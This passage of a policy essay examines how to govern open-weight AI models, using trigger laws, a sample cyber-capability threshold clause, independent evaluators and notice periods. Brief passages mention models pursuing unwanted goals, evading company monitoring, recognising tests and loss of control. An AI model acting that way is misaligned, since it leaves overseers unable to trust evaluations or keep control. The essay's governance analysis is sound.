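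Governments can also use the lag to reduce the danger. Trump's order included a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If defenders patch enough vulnerabilities before open models can find them, publishing those models will do less harm and the case for restricting them will be weaker. This approach suits software much better than biology, because people can sometimes patch software within days.

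As another kind of preparation, Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who produce advanced open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. American researchers would also work on ways to remove dangerous abilities and build in safeguards that users could not easily strip out. If they succeeded, the camps would have less to disagree about. But nobody knows whether such methods will work on the most capable models, and a government that relied on them would still need a rule in case they failed.

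### Improvisation and speed

Many observers saw the events of June as improvised. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process with a technical basis. If the observers are right, officials made up the rules when a model alarmed them and then put off the harder question of openness, much as the deferred-conflict argument predicts.

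The same events also weaken the argument. Its supporters expect money and lobbying to make it hard to restrict a model once it is valuable. Yet officials acted three days after Anthropic released its best models. By the company's account, this meant withdrawing a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials allowed partial access two weeks later and had agreed terms within three weeks. OpenAI also held back its newest models while the administration finished the framework. Officials obtained this restraint from two of the most powerful AI companies without new legislation.

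Officials may have moved so quickly partly because the developer was Anthropic. The administration had already put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials might have hesitated longer over a company with better access to the president. The episode shows that a government can restrict a valuable model, but it is weak evidence that two camps would honour terms they had agreed on years before, partly because no one here had to keep an earlier bargain under pressure.

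The speed also depended on the models being closed. Anthropic was losing business while Fable 5 was offline, which gave it a strong reason to offer concessions, and officials could wait until they were satisfied. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, officials could have threatened penalties, but they could not have offered to restore a model that was already public. The government would have to act before publication to have the same leverage over an open developer.

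## Automatic rules and the power to repeal them

In June 2026, American officials restricted two models within days of their release, but they improvised the terms and kept the power to change them. Legislators could instead write a restriction years in advance that takes effect automatically when a model reaches the threshold. This is a form of precommitment, which means acting now to make it hard or impossible to act differently later.

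### Ulysses and his crew

The standard example of binding oneself in advance comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among social scientists with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His later essay *Ulysses Revisited* explains that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. A ban on publishing model weights would attach a penalty, and a mandatory waiting period would impose a delay.

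Many writers have thought that constitutions work in the same way. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. But in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), Elster says he came to doubt the comparison after the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster noted that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. He thought Seip's remark too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that societies make constitutions to bind themselves.

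The camps in a threshold compromise are mostly trying to bind each other. Restriction advocates don't want to publish dangerous weights themselves, so a ban limits developers and not them. Openness advocates lose nothing from a rule that stops officials from interfering with models below the threshold. Each camp accepts a limit on itself in exchange for a limit on the other. A camp that agreed to a restriction only to get something in return will probably look for a way out, unlike Ulysses, who according to Spinoza thanked his crew afterwards for keeping him tied to the mast.

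Even in the story, it isn't obvious why the crew should obey Ulysses's first order and ignore his second. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on self-binding, Pelc (2026) says he discusses with his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Legislators who want to lift a restriction on AI models may have given in to lobbying, or they may have seen good evidence that the models are safe. A rule that stops them in the first case will also stop them in the second.

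### What the next legislature can undo

In a political community, powerful people must choose to obey the rules that constrain them. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could bind them as ropes bound Ulysses to the mast.

An ordinary law cannot protect an automatic rule from repeal. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) question the American principle that one legislature may not bind its successors, but acknowledge that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom. The Court stated it as early as 1810, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. If Congress banned the publication of dangerous models and forbade the ban's repeal, the next Congress could repeal it anyway. The main argument for this principle is that people who elect new representatives should be able to get new laws. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but it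 would need the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, far more than either camp has.

Legislators can still make a law politically hard to repeal. Levinson and Sachs point out that legislators can do this without forbidding repeal, by designing the law to create groups with a reason to defend it. This helps openness advocates more than restriction advocates. Businesses that build on open models gain a reason to defend openness below the threshold, while a restriction that has not yet taken effect attracts few new defenders.

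### How a trigger changes who wins a deadlock

A legislature can also decide in advance what happens if its successors fail to agree. A law with an automatic trigger specifies an event, and the restriction takes effect without another vote when that event occurs. Opponents must assemble a majority to stop it.

*Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin, 2017) gives several examples of laws that adjust automatically. Since 1970, for example, American unemployment benefits have lasted longer in any state where unemployment rises above certain levels. Before then, Congress passed a temporary extension in each recession, with delays and disputes every time.

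The US Senate shows how much the default matters, because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. The table assumes that the House and the president will accept whatever the Senate passes.

| Senators who favour restricting a dangerous open model | If no law exists | If a trigger has already fired |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | No restriction | Congress repeals the restriction |
| 45 | No restriction | The restriction stays |
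| 55 | No restriction | The restriction stays |
| 65 | Congress passes a restriction | The restriction stays |

The trigger changes the result when 41 to 59 senators favour restriction. Kamin calls such a range a gridlock zone and argues that a trigger has little lasting effect outside it. A president who supports the restriction can widen the zone by vetoing a repeal. Opponents would then need two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators could protect the restriction. A trigger therefore provides part of the penalty for breach that a threshold compromise needs, but only while advocates of restriction keep a large minority in the legislature.

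Defaults can also favour opponents of regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a draft federal law whose transparency and auditing requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Opponents of those requirements would only have to wait, but they would also lose the draft's freeze on some state powers over AI, which would expire at the same time. Biometric Update describes another bill, which covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but the old one would stand unless Congress approved the change.

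### Spending cuts that Congress traded away

The Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on 2 August 2011, is a good test of how a trigger holds up under political pressure. It required a joint committee of Congress to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013.

The act's drafters meant the cuts to be unpleasant for both parties, so that both would prefer to reach a deal. Kamin calls this a "loud alarm". Congress did not reach a deal. It postponed the cuts to 1 March 2013, removed $24 billion from the first year's total and let the rest take effect.

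After that, Congress kept raising the caps on the spending it approves each year. The table adds together the increases for defence and other programmes, based on the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) and, for 2020 and 2021, the Congressional Budget Office's *Sequestration Update Report* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Year of the deal | Increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
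| 2014 | 2013 | About $44 billion |
| 2015 | 2013 | About $18 billion |
| 2016 | 2015 | $50 billion |
| 2017 | 2015 | $30 billion |
| 2018 | 2018 | $143 billion |
| 2019 | 2018 | $153 billion |
| 2020 | 2019 | $169 billion |
| 2021 | 2019 | $153 billion |

By the end, Congress was raising the caps above their original levels as well as cancelling the automatic cuts. The original cap for 2020 was $1,208 billion, and the trigger would have lowered it by about $89 billion, but Congress set it at $1,288 billion. Congress could also spend outside the caps on emergencies and overseas wars. The act did not define either category or limit this spending, which came to about $102 billion in 2019.

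Each deal needed the agreement of 60 senators, so neither party could easily protect only its own favourite programmes. The parties therefore raised both caps together, by equal amounts until 2018. The trigger forced them to bargain, but they found it easier to agree to spend more than to reduce the deficit.

Still, the cuts stayed largely in place for three years, even though the people who wrote them had not expected them to happen. Another part of the trigger, which cut programmes that continue without an annual vote, lasted much longer. It exempted Social Security and Medicaid and limited the Medicare cut to 2 per cent. Congress kept these smaller cuts and extended them from 2021 to 2029, partly to offset the higher caps.

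Both parties wanted relief from the larger cuts, so each had something to offer the other. A restriction on open models would be less vulnerable to such a trade, because one camp would want it for its own sake. But that camp might still give it up for a policy it valued more.

### A deficit limit that depended on a vote

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had an exact threshold but no automatic consequence for crossing it. Governments were supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of national income. If a government failed to do so, the Council, made up of member states' ministers, had to vote at each stage on a recommendation from the Commission. A decision to press the country further needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding that country's own.

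In January 2003 the Council found that Germany had an excessive deficit, and in June it found the same of France. In the autumn, the Commission recommended that the Council formally order both to make cuts. The Council voted on 25 November but did not reach the required majority. It then adopted conclusions putting the proceedings "in abeyance" and welcoming promises from both governments to get their deficits below 3 per cent by 2005. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003), published the same day, said that the bank deeply regretted this.

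The Commission sued the Council. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004), the Council had followed a course that the treaty did not provide for. On 13 July 2004, the court annulled the Council's conclusions, but it could not annul the failure to reach a majority, because there was no decision to annul. The court accepted in its summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), that the procedure can stall in this way. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research centre, told Voice of America that the Council would still have the last word on fines.

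Deadlock therefore helped the governments that had broken the limit. Opponents with 40 per cent of the votes could block action, but they would lose under a rule that put the Commission's recommendation into effect unless two-thirds of the votes opposed it.

In 2011 the EU adopted something close to that second rule for countries that use the euro. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. But the Commission still has to recommend the fine. When Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission recommended setting them at zero, and the Council agreed. Changing the default had moved the political pressure from the Council to the Commission.

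### Abortion bans that waited for a court

The triggers in state abortion laws worked much more as legislators intended. Until 2022, the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* protected the right to abortion throughout the United States. Thirteen states passed bans that would take effect if the court overturned *Roe*. *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws* (Wallace-Wolf, 2026) quotes Louisiana's law, whose trigger was any Supreme Court decision that reversed *Roe* "in whole or in part".

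The court overturned *Roe* on 24 June 2022. According to KQED, three of the bans were due to take effect immediately and three after 30 days, while the other seven first needed an official to certify that the condition had been met. The 19th (2022) reported that by 5 July officials had provided every certification except Wyoming's. The bans in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas took effect on 25 August (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Three more GOP-led states enact abortion ‘trigger laws’*, 2022).

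Even this clear event left room for dispute. North Dakota's law depended on the Supreme Court's judgment, a formal document that usually follows the opinion by about a month. The state's attorney general certified the ban on 28 June, after the opinion but before the judgment. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court judgment triggers abortion bans in states, legislative action in others* (2022) reports that a state court ruled he had acted too early. He certified the ban again on 27 July, but a judge blocked it the day before it was due to start, while considering whether it violated the state constitution. A Wyoming judge also suspended that state's ban.

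The success of these laws is weaker evidence for triggers than it first appears. Idaho, Tennessee and Texas already had laws that prevented most abortions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), so the new bans changed less than they might have. Wallace-Wolf thinks states with trigger laws would probably have passed bans after the ruling anyway. Opponents of abortion also passed the trigger laws without giving up anything in return, so the laws were not compromises. They show that a trigger can work quickly when the legislature still wants the result, but not whether it would protect a bargain the majority had come to regret.

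### Why some triggers held

| Question | Budget Control Act | Stability and Growth Pact | Abortion trigger laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the event? | Congress did not enact the required savings | A government ran an excessive deficit and did too little about it | The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* |
| Who confirmed it? | The White House budget office calculated the cuts | The Council voted | A state official, or nobody |
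| Who still wanted the consequence? | Few people in either party | The Commission, but too few governments | Most legislators in many of the states |
| Who bore the burden? | Programmes that both parties valued | The governments in breach | Mainly patients and clinics |
| What happened? | The cuts began, then Congress traded most of them away | The procedure stalled | Most bans took effect within about two months |

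A clear triggering event helps to enforce an automatic rule, but it isn't enough. Congress had clearly failed to enact the savings, and it still raised the caps. The European deficit limit was a precise number, but ministers had to judge whether a government had taken effective action, and they knew their own governments might need leniency later.

Continuing support probably made the most difference. Legislatures in the states that kept their bans wanted them, whereas the American budget cuts had few supporters by the time they began. Support also depends on who has to comply. The state legislators imposed most of the burden on other people, but European ministers would have had to order two of the largest governments in the Council to make painful cuts.

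The person whom a rule requires to act can also refuse. A 2003 law on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, requires the president to propose legislation if general taxes are likely to pay for 45 per cent or more of the programme. This condition produced warnings every year from 2007 to 2013, and Congress took no direct action on any of them. Kamin reports that Obama refused to send proposals, partly because he thought the requirement was unconstitutional.

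These three records cannot show exactly how much each factor matters. But they suggest that a threshold for open models should name an event that officials can confirm without a vote, and that restriction advocates should not expect the threshold to survive if they lose most of their support.

### A clause for open models

The European threshold is based on training computation, which is easy to check but would make a poor trigger for a ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models whether or not they are dangerous.

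A developer can also improve a model's results by letting it do more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold rule imposes duties based on this later computation. It recommends using training computation only to identify models that may need a closer look.

The following clause does that. It is an invented example and covers only cyberattacks, because biology has no comparable test.

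1. No agency may prohibit or delay the publication of a model's weights, except under this clause.
2. A developer must submit a model to the testing agency before publishing its weights if training took more than 10^26 operations.
3. The agency shall remove the model's safety training and give it 20 attempts at the simulated attack in the sealed schedule to this law, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. The model is above the line if it completes the attack at least three times. The first full set of attempts is final.
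4. When the agency reports that a model is above the line, nobody may publish the weights of that model or of any model derived from it. The ban needs no further vote or order.
5. The developer may not publish during the test. If the agency has not reported within 60 days, the developer may publish.
6. The ban expires after two years unless the agency repeats the test on a network with up-to-date defences and the model again completes the attack at least three times.

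Once a model crosses the threshold, deadlock in Congress favours restriction, because item 4 takes effect without a vote. The clause's other defaults favour openness. The developer may publish if the agency misses its deadline, and the ban ends if the agency does not repeat the test after two years. The clause therefore specifies details that most proposals omit, including who bears the burden of proof and how a restriction ends.

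### Where the camps would still disagree

Developers would challenge the score first. A model that completes the attack in 10 per cent of attempts over the long run would still have about a one in three chance of crossing the line in a set of 20. A model with a 20 per cent rate would cross it about four times out of five. If the second model's developer could demand new tests until it got a lower score, five tests would give it about a 68 per cent chance of passing at least once. Item 3 therefore makes the first result final, but a developer that lost a valuable release through bad luck would have a fair complaint.

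The clause also doesn't specify which software tools the model may use during the test. Restriction advocates would want the agency to provide the best ones available, since attackers could add them later. Openness advocates could reply that this measures the tools as much as the model. The clause doesn't define "derived" either. A modified copy would clearly count, but a smaller model trained on the original model's answers might not.

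A developer could avoid the test by training a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress could lower that number, but more small developers would then have to wait for the agency. Congress could instead let the agency require the test for any model that scored well on public tests. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also give officials the discretion that openness advocates fear.

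Opponents of restriction could get around the clause without repealing it by weakening the agency. With too few staff, the agency would miss the 60-day deadline, and developers could publish. Restriction advocates might want to reverse item 5, so that a missed deadline meant no publication. Underfunding the same agency could then keep every large model private.

Lawmakers could also use exceptions to avoid an automatic rule. The budget caps lost much of their force because Congress could label spending as an emergency or war expense. An exception for models that serve "national security" could become just as broad, particularly if a Chinese developer had already published a similar model. An American company would then argue that the ban hurt only American companies, and it might be right that releasing its own model would add little marginal risk.

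Courts might cause more trouble for this clause than they did for the abortion bans. A state can resume enforcing a ban once a court lifts the suspension. But if a judge suspended item 4 for even a day, the developer could publish the weights, and the government would gain little by winning the case later. Congress could require anyone who considered the clause unconstitutional to sue soon after it became law, though courts may be reluctant to rule before anyone has a model at stake.

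### When the rule is wrong

A trigger that is hard to change can also keep a mistaken policy in place. Kamin, who generally favours automatic rules, thinks they work best when the new information is easy to measure and legislators can decide on the right response in advance. He doubts that a formula could account for new research on how strongly the climate responds to carbon emissions. Research on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers presents the same difficulty. If defenders made great progress the month after a ban began, the ban would still continue unchanged until it came up for renewal.

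Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, found that governments adopt triggers partly to bind future policymakers and avoid blame. He also found that triggers often make statistics political and policy harmfully rigid. An AI test that decided whether a company could publish a valuable model would attract much more political pressure than one that only informed officials. Anthropic's experience with its own rigid promises is consistent with Weaver's finding about rigidity.

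Wallace-Wolf argues that legislators cannot reason properly about circumstances they do not know, so a law meant only for the distant future rests on weaker judgement than one that people use and test all the time. He also objects that a legislature with a trigger law acts on a court's ruling before hearing the court's reasons. The AI clause would similarly impose a ban before anyone had read the agency's explanation of the test result.

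A related objection is that a trigger law may be popular when legislators pass it and unpopular when it takes effect. Wallace-Wolf does not find this decisive, because many laws stay in force after losing support, and the legislators in office can repeal them. But where repeal needs 60 votes in the Senate, 59 senators may agree that a threshold is wrong and still be unable to change it.

Legislators need to be more confident that a trigger is well designed if it will be hard to repeal. Suppose that, compared with having no rule, a good trigger gains 100 units in total and a bad one loses 20 units for each year it remains in force. If Congress could correct a bad trigger after one year, passing it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad design was below about 83 per cent. If deadlock kept a bad trigger in force for six years, that limit would fall to about 45 per cent.

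But having no trigger can also leave a country with an outdated policy. In 1983 Congress reformed Social Security, the American pension system, so that it would stay solvent for at least 75 years. The forecasts proved too optimistic. By 2016 officials expected the money to run out within 20 years, and Kamin notes that Congress had not responded. If legislators leave open models unregulated until they have better evidence, they may find it just as difficult to act when that evidence arrives.

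Congress could reduce the danger of a bad trigger by guaranteeing a quick vote on any proposal to change it and exempting that vote from the Senate's 60-vote requirement. It already uses such procedures for some budget and trade bills. A simple majority could then correct a mistaken threshold within weeks, but it could abandon a sound one as quickly, so restriction advocates would lose much of the protection that made the trigger worth having.

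## Independent judges, notice periods and exchanged concessions

An automatic rule can prevent deadlock, but somebody still has to interpret borderline test results, and a badly chosen threshold is hard to correct. The camps could make their bargain depend less on a single automatic trigger in four ways, each of which addresses a different weakness in the usual compromise. They could appoint an independent judge, give defenders time to prepare, restrict models in stages, or exchange concessions before any model reaches the threshold.

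### Letting an outsider decide

An independent body would make the decision. A developer would submit its model to the body for testing before publishing the weights, and the body's finding would have legal consequences.

Anthropic's 2026 risk report shows how an outsider can help. Doubling the pace of progress was one way to cross the company's threshold for automated research. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic said AI's effect on its research was less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a fuller, private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have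 been more informative than "less than two".

METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. A judge that took this long could use up most of the time before an open model caught up. A law would therefore need a deadline for the finding and a default outcome if the judge misses it.

The judge also has to know what a good test result proves. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) distinguishes exploring what a model can do from finding the limit of its abilities. Finding the limit requires giving the model harder and harder tasks until it fails some of them. If a model passes every task, its limit is still unknown, so the judge should not certify it as safe. Hard enough tasks are increasingly difficult to write. METR built a set of research problems that took human experts eight hours, and AI models soon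 did about as well as the humans had in their first two hours.

Appointing the judges would be contentious. Suppose each camp names one member of a panel and those two choose a chair. If impartial experts each judge a borderline model correctly 80 per cent of the time, three of them voting independently would reach the right majority about 90 per cent of the time. But if the camps' nominees always vote for their own side, the chair decides every case and the panel is right only 80 per cent of the time. The camps would then fight over the chair. They should choose one for a long fixed term, before anybody knows whose model the panel will judge first.

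Both camps would also want a right of appeal. A developer might complain that the panel used the wrong test, and restriction advocates might complain that it cleared a dangerous model. An appeal against clearance is useless once the weights are public, so developers would have to wait until the appeal period ended before publishing them. A short limit, perhaps 30 days, would stop opponents from using appeals to delay every release. If the appeal body could also reconsider how much danger was acceptable, the original dispute would start again there.

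### What companies let assessors see

AI companies have begun to admit outside assessors, which gives some evidence of the terms they will accept. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work under these terms. On 16 November OpenAI introduced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

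The table compares three of the arrangements. Transluce and Apollo Research are both organisations that test AI models.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, with continuing access | A team for six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Agreed in advance, including selected models and training records |
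| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there is no veto, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the power to redact.

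OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about access. He also quotes a restriction that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

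For a threshold rule, the worst of these terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. A judge would need to announce whether a new model had crossed the line while that model was still internal-only. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's executives. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights essential. They let readers judge how far to discount a report, but they do not supply the missing evidence.

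All these assessments cover closed companies, and OpenAI's mostly concern whether its models pursue unwanted goals and whether its monitoring would detect this. Certifying an open model would be simpler in some respects. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise during internal use and weaknesses in the company's own controls. But when a developer publishes weights, strangers will run the final version, and the company's controls no longer apply. The judge would need those weights, the freedom to retrain them, and enough computing power to do it well. A third problem is that models may still recognise tests.

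### Whether the judge stays independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, has close ties to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report suggests that it can still disagree with the company. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot make its examiner leave.

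Funding is another problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A levy on all large developers, open and closed, would keep any one of them from cutting off the judge's income.

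Even a well-funded judge needs a question it can answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are planning to audit AI companies before the companies have made standard claims that an auditor could check. She is writing about loss of control, for which there are no settled tests. A judge could more easily certify that a model had completed a specified cyberattack. If the law required the judge to decide only whether a model was "too dangerous", the judge would have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for openness, and the legislature would have deferred that conflict to the judge.

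### Time for defenders to prepare

A notice period gives society time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. It partly specifies what happens after a threshold is crossed, and it can also provide a reason to end a restriction.

The idea draws on Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks a permanent effort to keep such models from spreading would fail. The first model with a given ability may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of reproducing that ability then falls steeply, and within a couple of years it may run on a good gaming chip. A government trying to contain it would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

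She proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, they would use the time to:

- help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security
- put the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software
- plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

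Preparing for biological attacks would include screening synthetic DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection. Toner offers these as a sketch because she is not a specialist in either field.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made the more general case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They urge more adaptation because limiting access blocks good uses as well as bad ones and becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

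The time defenders have to prepare is the sum of *F*, the warning that forecasters give before a closed model gains the ability, *L*, the lag until an open model catches up, and *N*, any extra delay that the law imposes on publication. If defenders need *D* months, people are exposed for *D* − *F* − *L* − *N* months, or not at all if this is negative. For example, if defenders need 14 months, forecasters give 2 months' warning and the lag is 6 months, people are exposed for 6 months without a legal delay. A six-month delay would remove the exposure, but only if every capable developer observed it. Three more months of warning would instead halve the exposure, regardless of who published first.

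A delay of fixed length, tied to a list of defences, may appeal to both camps because it would give each much of what it says it wants. Toner finds that many people who call for restriction, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. She also tells openness advocates that showing a ban is unworkable does nothing about the attacks.

A notice period fails most obviously when nobody uses it. Hospitals and water companies may not have the staff to change their systems, however much warning they get. A law could release money for them automatically when the judge certifies that the threshold has been crossed. The law should also end the delay on a fixed date, because if the delay lasted until defenders were ready, opponents of openness could prolong it by doing the work slowly.

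The camps can also dispute when the period starts. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so meaningfully. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which began that June, then found no measurable improvement in novices' ability to complete the core tasks. If a publication delay had started with the forecast, it might have ended before the danger appeared.

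Toner expects societies to struggle to adapt if several dangers arrive at once. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is much less confident that societies can adapt to losing control of AI systems more capable than people, because societies have no experience of this. Restriction advocates who mainly fear that outcome have little reason to accept a notice period as their share of the bargain.

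### Several small decisions

Graded steps replace the single threshold with several, each with a modest consequence, which makes it easier to say what should follow when one is crossed. In a hypothetical example, a developer whose model reached a warning score on a test would have to give defenders 30 days' access before publishing the weights. At a higher score, this period would extend to six months, and approved researchers could use the model in the meantime. Only a confirmed ability to cause mass harm would keep the weights private, for up to two years.

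Developers have less reason to challenge a decision when they have less to lose from it. Suppose a challenge takes 30 units and has an even chance of winning. If the developer would lose 100 units from a single finding, a challenge is worth (0.5 × 100) − 30 = 20. If the same loss comes in four steps of 25, challenging any one step is worth 12.5 − 30 = −17.5, so the developer should comply. The milder steps could also rely on weaker evidence. Painter suggests that as tests become less informative, some triggers could depend on how people use models or on incident reports.

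But a developer that expects all four steps may fight the first as hard as it would fight a single change worth 100. A camp can also lose most of what it was promised through a series of changes, each too small to be worth resisting, as Powell's model of gradual concessions predicts.

The last step is also hard to make small. A developer can move from 10 approved users to 200, but the stage after approved downloads is publication to everybody. The weights can also leak during the intermediate stages. If each of 200 research groups has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Letting researchers use the model on the developer's computers avoids this risk, but they lose some of the freedom that makes open weights useful to them.

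### Concessions that each camp can lose

The camps could also exchange concessions immediately. The law would protect a developer's right to publish models below the threshold. In return, Congress would authorise in advance a restriction on models above it, to take effect for a limited time when the judge certified that a model had crossed the threshold. Officials would need a new certificate to renew the restriction. The deal would therefore specify how a restriction ends, and officials could not reimpose one merely because circumstances had changed, as Lutnick reserved the right to do in June.

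Each camp would need something to lose by breaking the deal. Congress could link the two halves of the law, so that repealing the restriction would also end the protection for open models. In the earlier example, openness advocates who had grown stronger could gain 15 by breaking their promise. If losing the protection would hurt them by 20, they should keep the promise. However, a camp with enough votes to repeal the restriction may also have enough to remove the link. A penalty outside the legislature's control would be stronger.

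In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine what makes such promises believable between states. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so give them less reason to attack first. Some of the difficulties are smaller for companies and officials within one country, because courts can enforce their contracts. The table applies the main kinds of commitment to open models, with invented examples.

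| Kind of commitment | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise does damage later | A developer publicly promises not to release a certified model | The damage may be less than the gain |
| Sunk cost | A party spends money now, whatever it does later | An open developer builds a safety laboratory | An insincere developer would build one too |
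| Reducible cost | A party pays now and recovers the money by keeping its word | A developer deposits a bond | The bond may be too small |
| Foreclosure | A party removes its own ability to break the promise | A developer trains a model that lacks the dangerous ability | Outsiders may be unable to confirm this |

Patell and Guest are doubtful about sunk costs, because the party that plans to exploit its rival later has the most to gain from making it feel safe now. They find reducible costs more promising. An independent third party would hold a bond of money or other assets in escrow and return it only if the owner kept its promise. An open developer's bond would have to exceed what it could gain by publishing a certified model. A $120 million bond would deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million, but not one that stood to gain $1 billion.

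They call this the power shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a party that powerful AI has made far richer, so they suggest increasing the deposit over time. A return date creates another weakness, since the owner can wait until it gets the money back and then break the promise. To address this, they propose depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips in another country that it operates remotely. For open developers, the equivalent could be subsidised computing power that they would lose if they published a restricted model.

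A deposit is harder to find for the other side. Congress could set up a fund to compensate developers if officials restricted their models after the judge had cleared them. But the money would come from taxpayers, so the officials who broke the promise might hardly notice. Losing the power to restrict models at all would probably deter them more.

Parties can also change their minds, which Patell and Guest call type shift. A promise may be sincere when a government or company makes it and unreliable once other people are in charge. Mistral's turn away from publishing its best model shows how quickly this can happen. Foreclosure would solve the problem, but training an open model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count as foreclosure, since anybody with the weights can cheaply undo it. The model must lack the dangerous ability, and a model that is good at science in general may acquire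 it anyway.

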